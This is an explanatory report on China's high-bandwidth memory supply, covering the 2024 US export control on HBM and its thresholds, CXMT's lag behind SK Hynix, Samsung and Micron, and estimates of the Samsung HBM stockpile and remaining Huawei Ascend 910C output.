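# China's supply of high-bandwidth memory: CXMT's lag, the Samsung stockpile and Huawei's Ascend output

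## What high-bandwidth memory is and which memory the US rule controls

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the working memory of most AI chips. It is a stack of DRAM dies, the same basic kind of memory used in laptops and phones, placed right beside the processor so that data can move between the two very fast. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to make it too. Huawei's Ascend line of AI processors is among the Chinese chips that need HBM. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB of it and the later 950DT also uses it, while the 950PR appears to use a slower kind of memory.

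US export rules have restricted the sale of HBM to China since December 2024, so the number of AI chips China can build depends in part on how much HBM it stored before the rules took effect and how much it can now make. Supply is also tight outside China. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes much of the recent rise in DRAM costs, an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, to memory makers shifting production from ordinary DRAM to HBM.

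### Why an AI chip needs it, and how a stack works

A language model writes its answer one token (roughly a word fragment) at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. Suppose the weights fill 70 GB and the model uses all of them for every token. Four stacks of HBM3 together deliver about 3,280 GB/s, so reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most about 47 tokens a second, however fast the processor does arithmetic. With eight packages of LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, which deliver about 550 GB/s, the limit is roughly 8 tokens a second. Serving many users at once eases the limit, because the processor can read the weights once for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so capacity starts to matter as well as speed.

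HBM gets its speed mostly from having many data lines. An LPDDR package typically has 16 to 64, each running very fast, while an HBM stack has 1,024 in generations up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4. To fit so many connections into a small area, manufacturers thin each DRAM die, etch holes through it and fill them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), link the layers of the stack, usually 8 or 12 of them. A base die at the bottom holds the interface circuits and passes data between the DRAM layers and the outside. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry a thousand such fine wires per stack, so the stack and the processor usually sit together on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. The memory maker sells the finished stack, and a packaging company joins it to the processor, so HBM crosses borders as a separate product and export rules can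 cover it separately.

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data lines times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. The figures below are typical; suppliers sell faster and slower grades of each generation.

| Generation | Data lines | Speed per line (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Usual capacity (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.0–2.4 | 256–307 | 4–8 |
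| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.2–3.6 | 410–461 | 8–16 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 16–24 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 | about 1,200 | 24–36 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 and up | 2,048 and up | 36–48 |

### The threshold

The US control comes from an interim final rule of December 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the reason plainly. China's own AI chips rely on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow Chinese attempts to build up domestic production of such chips. The rule added an entry, 3A090.c, to the list of controlled goods. It covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per mm², where

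$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth of the package or stack (GB/s)}}{\text{area of the package or stack (mm}^2)}$$

The rule divides bandwidth by area because, BIS explains, a limit on bandwidth alone would leave an opening for chips that use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. For example, a first-generation HBM stack, from 2015, delivered only 128 GB/s, half as much as basic HBM2, but took up only about 40 mm². Two of them would fit in the space of one HBM2 stack and provide the same bandwidth. A limit of 200 GB/s per stack would have let them through, but their density of 3.2 GB/s per mm² is well above the rule's threshold.

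The next table applies the formula to later memory. The footprints are assumptions based on typical outer dimensions for each kind of part, which differ somewhat between suppliers. The right-hand column also uses a second threshold, 3.3 GB/s per mm², which determines whether a stack can qualify for an exception to the licence requirement.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed footprint | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Where it falls |
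| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPDDR5X, 64 data lines | 68 | 12.4 × 14 mm (174 mm²) | 0.4 | below 2 |
| HBM2 at 2.0 Gb/s | 256 | 7.75 × 11.87 mm (92 mm²) | 2.8 | between 2 and 3.3 |
| HBM2 at 2.4 Gb/s | 307 | 7.75 × 11.87 mm (92 mm²) | 3.34 | barely above 3.3 |
| HBM2E at 3.2 Gb/s | 410 | 10 × 11 mm (110 mm²) | 3.7 | above 3.3 |
| HBM2E at 3.6 Gb/s | 461 | 10 × 11 mm (110 mm²) | 4.2 | above 3.3 |
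| HBM3 at 6.4 Gb/s | 819 | 11 × 11 mm (121 mm²) | 6.8 | above 3.3 |

Most of these results would hold even if the footprint were off by a fair amount. Basic HBM2 would have to cover more than 128 mm² to fall outside the control, and the slower HBM2E more than 124 mm² to drop below 3.3. The LPDDR package would have to shrink to a fifth of its size to be controlled. Only the faster HBM2 is sensitive to a small error, because it would drop below 3.3 if its footprint were little more than 1 mm² larger.

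The rule controlled all HBM in production when it was issued, not only HBM better than HBM2E, as some accounts claim. BIS wrote that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold", and the arithmetic above shows that even HBM2 exceeds it comfortably. The legal analysis in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) also concludes that every stack then in production falls under 3A090.c. The confusion may come from the 3.3 line, which does separate older HBM from newer, but only sets the terms of an exception for which HBM2E already fails to qualify.

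### Packages, other standards, and memory already joined to a processor

A technical note to the entry defines what counts as HBM. If a stack sits inside a package, the exporter must calculate bandwidth density from the bandwidth and area of the whole package. Extra package area lowers the density. Using the figures above, an HBM2E stack at 461 GB/s would fall to 2 GB/s per mm² in a package of about 230 mm².

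The note also covers DRAM with a density above 2 that does not follow the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry body that defines memory types. So a Chinese buyer could not avoid the rule by ordering a stack with a non-standard interface and another name. The note still counts a stack as HBM if it is attached to a small logic chip that only controls the stack and handles its connection to other chips.

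3A090.c does not cover HBM that is already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The exporter must instead check 3A090.a and 3A090.b, the entries for AI chips, which set limits based on the chip's computing throughput and its throughput per area of die. BIS considered these entries sufficient to address the memory inside such packages, and said its concern was HBM shipped as a stand-alone product. HBM could therefore enter China without a licence under 3A090 if it was packaged with a processor weak enough to stay under those limits, which later gave buyers a possible way around the rule.

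### Who needs a licence, and who can get one

Anyone sending controlled HBM to China (which here includes Hong Kong) needs a licence. The same requirement covers Macau and the other countries in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries. BIS presumes approval when neither the recipient nor its parent company has its headquarters in one of these places, so a foreign electronics company with a plant in China can expect a licence. BIS presumes denial for all other buyers, including any headquartered in China. An exporter also needs a licence to send HBM to any other country if it knows the HBM is for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

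All this would have had little effect if it had stopped at American goods, since two of the three big suppliers are Korean. BIS therefore brought HBM under an existing "foreign direct product" rule, § 734.9(h) of the export regulations, through which the United States claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if their production depends on specified US technology, software or tools. Could Samsung or SK Hynix argue that their stacks fall outside it? It would be hard. In the same document, while discussing a separate rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS wrote that one can presume at least one qualifying US tool in the making of any integrated circuit. (The document also tightened controls on the tools for making HBM, which bear on CXMT.)

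### The exception for older HBM

Some older HBM can still be exported to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets the conditions, mainly to prevent loose stacks from being diverted between the memory maker and the finished chip.

Only HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm² qualifies. On the footprints assumed above, only basic HBM2 meets that limit. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country and have no Chinese parent. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the stacks must go straight to the site that will package them. Distributors and other middlemen may not take part, except for freight or customs agents that the packaging site hires. The stacks may not go to a facility in China that also produces advanced chips.

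The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. A site with a US or allied owner confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it on to the designer. Any other site, such as a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them and checks the count against the number shipped before passing the chips to the buyer. If the two counts differ by more than 1%, shipments stop until the exporter finds the reason. An exporter who cannot explain the discrepancy must report it to BIS within 60 days of noticing it. BIS expected only about ten such reports a year.

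Chinese chip designers can qualify for the exception if no other rule bars them from receiving the memory. Huawei doesn't qualify because it has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2019. The finished chip also generally has to stay below the thresholds for AI chips, so the exception has some use for products such as network or programmable chips with HBM2 but is practically useless for AI accelerators.

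BIS also issued a temporary general licence that lets companies from outside the embargoed countries keep sending HBM through Chinese parts of their supply chains without applying for individual licences. Ordinary products containing the memory, such as consumer electronics, may go to users anywhere, but AI chips containing it must go to users outside China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) identifies an apparent drafting error: the general licence lifts the licence requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), but BIS put the requirement for HBM in § 742.6(a)(6)(i). Under the 2024 text, the general licence for HBM ends on December 31, 2026.

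### Dates, and changes since

The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until December 31, which gave buyers four weeks to stock up. A savings clause also allowed exports without a licence for HBM that was aboard a carrier on January 6, 2025, on its way to a port under an actual order, if the export was complete by February 3.

BIS has changed its chip controls several times since then, and the changes have repeatedly involved HBM. In January 2025 it told foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. For exports completed in 2027, one way to overcome that presumption is to show that the package contains no HBM and has fewer than 35 billion transistors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. In effect, BIS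 treats HBM as a sign that a chip is meant for AI.

A year later, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed the policy on some finished chips for China. Under § 742.6(b)(10)(iii), BIS now reviews applications case by case for processors such as Nvidia's H200, within limits on computing throughput and total memory bandwidth (6,500 GB/s). HBM sold separately is covered by (b)(10)(ii), which the 2024 rule created. BIS may license the sale of an H200 containing six stacks of HBM3E to a Chinese company, but it still presumes denial for the same six stacks on their own.

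The latest revision, which took effect on November 19, 2026, mainly restricts overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The official summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) lists no change to the HBM control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new data-centre control leaves out 3A090.c, and that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The 2 GB/s per mm² threshold and the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers therefore appear unchanged since BIS wrote them in 2024.

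## How far CXMT trails SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron

Chinese chip designers depend on CXMT because foreign HBM is mostly off limits to them. Estimates of how far CXMT trails range from one generation to five years, largely because they measure different things. In late 2026 it was about two steps behind in the process that makes DRAM dies. In finished HBM it was two or three steps behind when comparing products at the same stage, or roughly three to four years. In phone memory it had almost caught up. TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) reports that CXMT was mass-producing its newest low-power DRAM by early September, while SK Hynix planned its first shipments for the second half of the year.

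### DRAM nodes

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Each new manufacturing generation, or node, shrinks the cell so that more bits fit on a wafer. In order, the nodes are 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ (Samsung and SK Hynix write the last three as 1a, 1b and 1c). The capacitor still has to hold enough charge, so the hole it is built in gets narrower but not much shallower. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* puts the ratio of depth to width at 40:1 in the 1x era and closer to 60:1 for advanced nodes. The contacts that join each transistor to its capacitor and its data line also shrink, and they must not touch the control line buried next to them.

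The leading makers print the hardest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls bar CXMT from buying EUV machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) ones. In one exposure, these can print lines with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of about 40 nm at best. To go finer, a manufacturer coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and removes the line, leaving two thinner ones. Doing this twice gives four. This method, self-aligned quadruple patterning, can in principle reduce the half-pitch from 40 nm to about 10 nm, but every added step increases the risk of ruining the wafer. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV cuts the number of process steps by 20% to 30% on advanced nodes and saves 3% to 5% of yield. Micron did not use EUV through the 1β node and uses it for only one layer of 1γ. Zakaria therefore expected CXMT to reach 1β with DUV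 but have great trouble at 1γ.

Zakaria judged 1z sufficient for HBM up to HBM3. HBM's speed comes mostly from its many data lines, so an older node mainly makes the die larger. TechPowerUp, citing a teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights, reports that CXMT's 1z-class process, G4, stores 0.239 gigabits (Gb) per mm². A 16 Gb die made on it measures 67 mm². HBM3 stacks commonly use 16 Gb dies and cover about 121 mm², which leaves plenty of room for TSVs and wiring. The 24 Gb dies that give HBM3E its higher capacity would each need about 100 mm² at that density before any TSVs, so they would fit much more tightly.

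In late 2025 Zakaria put CXMT three nodes behind, because it was making 1z while the three leaders were shipping 1γ. On September 20, 2026, CXMT announced mass production on its next process, G5, as Zhang and Tao reported in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026). In early 2025 TechInsights had expected only samples by the second half of 2026, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* for the research firm SemiAnalysis, treat G5 as equivalent to 1α, which puts CXMT's best process two nodes behind. But they expected G4 to account for most of CXMT's output in 2026, so the gap for most of its production was still about three nodes. CXMT also announced G5 with two phone memory chips, not HBM.

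CXMT considers its G5 process comparable with the most advanced nodes in mass production, according to Li's *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough* (2026). The company gives a half-pitch of 11.95 nm for the "active area", the strips of silicon that hold the transistors, and Shilov's *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* (2026) calls the process "12nm-class" in its headline. According to a summary that tonyget posted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, TechInsights compares nodes by a different number, a feature size, F, calculated from the cell's area, and the active half-pitch is generally a few nanometres smaller than F. G5's F may therefore be 14 or 15 nm. Another TechInsights text, reposted by SemiWiki, gives 12 to 14 nm for the leaders' 1α and 1β, so the half-pitch fits 1α better than 1γ.

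In October CXMT also announced server memory with a new kind of cell, due by the end of 2026. Nam (2026) writes in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* that the cell covers 4F², a third less than the standard 6F², and that Samsung and SK Hynix have such cells only on their roadmaps. But a cell's actual area also depends on F, the minimum feature size. At 16 nm, about where CXMT was until recently, a 4F² cell takes 4 × 16² = 1,024 nm², about as much as a standard cell at 13 nm. If it works, the new cell would make up for CXMT's lithography being roughly one node behind. Nam found yields, customers and shipments all unconfirmed.

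### HBM generations and years

CXMT's HBM3 is late. In October 2025 DIGITIMES reported that the company had delivered samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. By April, Korean reports had put that schedule in doubt, according to Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. Industry insiders told ZDNet Korea that HBM3 was still in testing and that CXMT had only enough supplies for a sample run, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. But in June the Seoul Economic Daily reported that CXMT had reached parity on HBM3, according to Zafar's *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years*.

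These reports conflict less than they seem to. The Daily's sources meant that CXMT could make working HBM3, and said that yield was still a constraint. In August, *CXMT Puts the Spotlight on 'Low-Power DRAM,' an HBM Alternative* (Kim, 2026) reported that CXMT had missed its first-half target for mass production because of low yields and an unstable TSV process.

CXMT may largely skip HBM3. Wang and colleagues thought this increasingly likely in June because customers planning chips for 2027 wanted more competitive memory. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, meaning small runs before a process reaches normal yield. Two Chinese chip designers, Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were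 already testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT *planned* to start producing HBM3E, with limited output over the next two months. Most likely the August report was about trial runs and the Reuters report was about the first output meant for sale.

The table also includes a September estimate from *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet Newsway.

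| Date | Source | CXMT's position | Lag given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | DIGITIMES | HBM3 samples at Huawei | three to four years |
| Late 2025 | Zakaria | HBM2 | more than two HBM generations; three DRAM nodes |
| April 2026 | Tsai | HBM3 mass production unlikely in 2026 | none given |
| June 2026 | Zafar | can make HBM3, but yield is a constraint | three years; also "three generations" |
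| June 2026 | Wang and colleagues | struggling to stabilise supply of 8-high HBM3 | none given for HBM |
| August 2026 | Kim | HBM3 mass production delayed | none given in years |
| August 2026 | The Information | HBM3E in small quantities | none given |
| September 2026 | 신 | HBM3E production under way | one generation; three to five years in yield and performance |
| October 2026 | Reuters | HBM3E samples delivered, limited production planned | at least one generation |

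The smallest estimate of CXMT's lag, one generation, compares its trial production of HBM3E with the leaders' mass production of HBM4. The gap is two generations if only samples are counted, because Samsung said in July that it had shipped samples of HBM4E, the version after HBM4. The gap in mass production is three generations. *Mass Production of Next-Generation Low-Power DRAM, CXMT, Imminent* (Kim, 2026) puts China's mass production at HBM2E in August, with HBM3 and HBM3E still to come before HBM4. HBM3E is hardly obsolete, though, since it brought in most of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters.

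One way to measure the lag is to compare when each company started making the same product. SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3 in June 2022 and of HBM3E in March 2024. If CXMT starts limited HBM3E production around the end of 2026, it will be almost three years behind SK Hynix. If volume production comes only in late 2027, the lag will be nearer four years. On HBM3, the lag had already passed four years by August 2026. Comparing start dates understates CXMT's lag, because it counts a production line that discards most of its output the same as one that works well.

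CXMT's HBM3E probably does not perform to standard yet. The industry specification allows up to about 1,230 GB/s per stack, but one of Reuters' sources said that in testing CXMT's version came closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. If this refers to bandwidth, a CXMT stack delivers less than about 1,000 GB/s, the midpoint between the two SK Hynix products. This is one anonymous account of early samples, and the product may improve. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that departs from the industry standard, which they think could close the bandwidth gap.

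### What a yield of 20% to 30% means

Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, SK Hynix would get about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many good units from the same number started.

A stack can fail at two stages. The wafer may yield bad dies, or good dies may be damaged or badly joined in stacking. The overall yield is the product of the two:

$$\text{overall yield} = \text{die yield} \times \text{stacking yield}$$

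Reuters puts CXMT's overall yield at up to 30% and SK Hynix's at 70%, without separating die losses from stacking losses. It would be a mistake to multiply these figures to get an overall yield of 21%, as one could if 30% of dies worked and 70% of the stacks made from them worked.

Wang and colleagues' model assumes a die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70% for 8-high HBM3, or about 25% overall. If CXMT started with 800 dies, testing would leave 280 good ones, enough for 35 stacks, of which 24 or 25 would work. A perfect process would make 100. Testing matters a great deal because one bad die can ruin a whole stack. If CXMT stacked untested dies at this yield, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain eight good ones.

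Stacking gets harder with height. If each layer has a 97% chance of going on without a fault, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.97^{8} \approx 78\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.97^{12} \approx 69\%$$

for 8 and 12 layers. Run backwards, a stacking yield of 70% at 8 layers means about 95.6% per layer. The same success rate would give only 59% at 12 layers, and with a die yield of 35% the overall figure drops to about 20%. That happens to be the bottom of Reuters' range, although HBM3E dies may well have a different yield from HBM3 dies.

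Real faults are not as independent as this assumes. CXMT plans to use mass reflow-molded underfill (MR-MUF), SK Hynix's bonding method, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. MR-MUF heats and joins all the dies in a stack at once, so warping can spoil several joints together. (Wang and colleagues consider it still debatable which method CXMT uses.)

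Some earlier numbers look optimistic compared with the recent ones. In October 2025 DIGITIMES relayed claims that CXMT's HBM3 yield trailed Samsung's only narrowly. Zakaria's more cautious experts, who doubted that the yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026, seem to have been more accurate.

At a 25% yield, CXMT has to pay for four attempts to get one good stack, compared with about 1.4 at SK Hynix's yield. If an attempt costs both companies the same, CXMT's good stacks cost 2.8 times as much to make. They can still be worth buying, because CXMT's customers cannot simply order from SK Hynix. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers had turned to unofficial channels, where HBM can cost several times more, and still could not get enough to raise output. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had already raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs climbed.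 Production also gives CXMT a chance to learn, and it has already sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to improve the yield.

CXMT itself has less reason to make HBM, because ordinary DRAM is so profitable. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, at much better margins. They expect the government to push the company towards HBM anyway. It is unclear from CXMT's documents for its 2026 stock market listing how much of a priority HBM is. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary and low-power DRAM, and Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. However, TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Phoenix News, reports that HBM and its packaging are priorities within the 9 billion yuan that CXMT set aside for research. Wang and colleagues' account is probably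 more reliable because it is based on the prospectus itself, but a general research budget could fund HBM without naming it.

### Whether controls on tools will hold CXMT back

The US also restricts many of the tools for making HBM, including the machines that etch TSVs. Zakaria thinks China can already replace most of these tools. The holes for TSVs are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can etch holes 1 micrometre wide and several hundred deep. Zakaria reaches a similar conclusion about the tools for etching capacitors and depositing thin films, but warns that Chinese suppliers may exaggerate what their machines can do.

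Kim's report of an unstable TSV process is some evidence against this view, because a machine that can cut the right hole may not do so reliably on every die. Wang and colleagues also suspect that limited equipment and a lack of know-how keep CXMT's yields down. They call stacking the major obstacle, but in their own model 65% of dies fail and only 30% of stacks do. If the model is roughly right, CXMT has more to gain from improving its die yield than its stacking yield.

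According to Zakaria, no export control covered the bonding machines used for HBM as of late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that several Chinese companies are developing their own machines. Materials may be a bigger problem. MR-MUF depends on a special compound that fills the gaps between dies. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese company NAMICS, and the two spent years developing their version of the compound. CXMT would have to go through a similar process with another supplier.

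According to Zakaria, China as a whole meets only about 15% of its need for advanced etching tools and 5% to 10% of its need for deposition tools, so CXMT's factories must still rely heavily on foreign machines. Those bought before the controls keep working, at least while spare parts last. Japan is another possible source. BIS exempted it and the Netherlands from the foreign direct product rule it wrote for chipmaking tools in December 2024, so what Japanese companies may sell to CXMT depends largely on Japan's own restrictions. Stockpiled and Japanese tools could reduce the effect of the controls on etching and deposition for years, but they would not give CXMT EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

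CXMT's recent record suggests that it can solve some of its problems with practice. In 2025 it was reportedly struggling to add high-κ metal gates, which make the transistors around the memory cells faster and less leaky. Zakaria attributed this to inexperience rather than missing equipment, and G5, now in mass production, uses these gates. CXMT may also learn to make HBM3E with practice, because nothing in it clearly requires a tool that CXMT cannot get.

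HBM4 is harder to make because the leading versions have a base die made on an advanced logic process, the kind used for processors, and SMIC, China's main logic chipmaker, has struggled to get past 7 nm without EUV. Zakaria expects CXMT to manage a lesser HBM4, with either a 12 nm logic base die or one made on a DRAM process, which would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. A competitive HBM4E would probably require both DRAM around the 1γ node and an advanced logic base die, and the lack of EUV hinders both.

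## How much Samsung memory China stored, and how long it lasts

While CXMT was still learning to make HBM, Huawei built its Ascend chips with memory from abroad, mostly from Samsung. The most widely repeated estimate, which comes only from SemiAnalysis, is that China stored 13 million stacks before the US rule took effect, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. That number fits what Samsung and the Korean government have published, but a much smaller one would too.

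### The buyers and the seller

Chinese companies began buying more HBM in early 2024 because they expected US curbs. In August, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported for Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and some start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM. According to one of their sources, China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, which Huawei was already using in its Ascend chips. Huawei did not get all of the HBM, because other companies, including Tencent and satellite manufacturers, were also buying it.

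Samsung had HBM to sell because it was having trouble selling to Nvidia, the biggest customer. The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* (2025) describes SK Hynix as Nvidia's main supplier and Samsung as struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements. The other two makers had little to offer China. According to Yang and colleagues, SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for 2024 and almost all for 2025, and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. Buyers also had nine months of warning from US signals before the rule came out, by AI Frontiers' count.

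### Where the 13 million comes from

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, April 2025) gives the total of 13 million stacks. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) adds that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Samsung shipped its other 4.4 million at other times, and the remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by other routes.

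SemiAnalysis credits its charts to its own data and to company reports, and gives no shipping records or calculation alongside the numbers. The period is also unclear, because right after the claim about one month, SemiAnalysis writes that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter".

Other sources mostly repeat the total, so they don't confirm it. AI Frontiers splits it differently, with 6 million stacks from Samsung before the final month and 7 million during it. It probably got the 6 million by subtracting 7 million from the 13 million total, which would wrongly credit Samsung with the 1.6 million stacks from elsewhere. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought Samsung might have supplied much of the stockpile, possibly through shell companies. Samsung has neither confirmed nor denied the number. The Korea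 Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that the company refused to confirm anything about its clients.

### Checking it against Samsung's sales and Korea's exports

AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, or at least $143 each. The research institute Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per GB for memory that reached China after the rule, or $240 for a 16 GB stack. At these prices, the 7 million stacks would cost $1.0 to $1.7 billion and the 11.4 million would cost $1.6 to $2.7 billion.

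| Compared with | Size | Samsung stacks for China | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung's memory revenue, 2024 | about $60 billion | 11.4 million | 3–5% |
| Growth of Samsung's sales in China, 2024 | about $16 billion | 11.4 million | 10–17% |
| Revenue of Samsung's chip division, last quarter of 2024 | about $21 billion | 7 million | 5–8% |
| South Korea's chip exports, December 2024 | $14.5 billion | 7 million | 7–12% |
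| SK Hynix's exports of multi-chip packages, December 2024 | about $1.8 billion | 7 million | 54–91% |

The first two rows use sales figures from The Korea Times, and the third uses Samsung's results. The export total comes from SemiMedia's *South Korea's 2024 chip exports surge 43.9%* (2025). Multi-chip packages are the trade category that includes HBM. The December figure is calculated from DIGITIMES's January figure of $1.29 billion, which it reported as a 29.8% fall from December.

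Samsung could easily have sold this much without it standing out in its accounts. In December 2024, South Korea's trade ministry said that Samsung's HBM exports to China were small relative to sales, while foreign media put China's share of Samsung's HBM exports at about 20%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. Both can be true, because a fifth of Samsung's HBM exports could still be a few per cent of its memory revenue.

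HBM stockpiling is very unlikely to be the main reason Samsung's sales in China jumped 53.8% in 2024, although the Korea Times reports that analysts widely attribute the jump to it. For 11.4 million stacks to account for the whole $16 billion increase, each would need to have cost about $1,400. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix saw strong growth in China in 2024* (2025) instead credits Chinese consumer subsidies and a recovering memory market, and Samsung's average memory price did rise by about 63% that year.

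To ship 7 million stacks in one month, Samsung would have needed 56 million DRAM dies, at 8 per stack. A wafer holds roughly 580 dies of about 110 mm², so Samsung would have used some 97,000 wafers with no losses, or 138,000 if 70% of the dies ended up in working stacks. The higher figure is more than half of what CXMT's factories could process in a month in 2025 for all kinds of memory. Making HBM takes months, so Samsung would have had to start most of these stacks before BIS announced the rule. That is plausible, because Reuters had already reported in the summer that the curbs were coming. But Samsung would have had to build up a large stock of an old product or divert stacks meant for other customers.

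Samsung's HBM sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 1.9 times those of a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025). A rush to beat the deadline could explain the increase, but so could growing sales of HBM3E, which overtook HBM3 in the same quarter.

Korea's export figures for early 2025 are not much help either. Chip exports to China in January were $5.6 billion, down 22.5%, or about $1.6 billion, from a year earlier. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributes the fall largely to the HBM restrictions. But if Samsung had spread its other 4.4 million stacks over the first eleven months of 2024, they would have been worth only $60 to $100 million a month, so most of the drop must have had other causes. Korea's exports of multi-chip packages to Taiwan also fell sharply that January, to $994 million,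 and analysts quoted by KED Global saw a seasonal pattern. Exports of multi-chip packages to China and Hong Kong in December 2024 would be a better test, because an extra billion dollars or more should be easy to see.

### From stacks to chips

A 910C takes eight 16 GB stacks, so the stockpile could supply at most

$$\frac{13{,}000{,}000}{8} = 1{,}625{,}000$$

chips, which is SemiAnalysis's 1.6 million. This limit assumes that Huawei got every stack and that every chip worked. Once Huawei has joined memory to a processor, a failed package normally wastes all eight stacks. If 80% of packages work, the limit is 1.3 million chips. At 70%, which AI Frontiers assumes when converting China's own HBM output into chips, it is about 1.14 million, though AI Frontiers still gives 1.6 million for the stockpile.

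Epoch AI calculated in 2026 how much was left at the start of that year. It assumed that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. With a packaging yield of 80%, these used

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6 \text{ million stacks}$$

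The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 attempts at a 910C, of which 280,000 would work.

Call Huawei's share of the stockpile *s* and the packaging yield *y*. With the chips already made held fixed, the number of further 910Cs, in millions, is

$$\frac{13sy - 6.08}{8}$$

where 6.08 million is the number of stacks inside the working chips already made. The next table gives the results.

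| Huawei's share | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | none | 20,000 | 118,000 |
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
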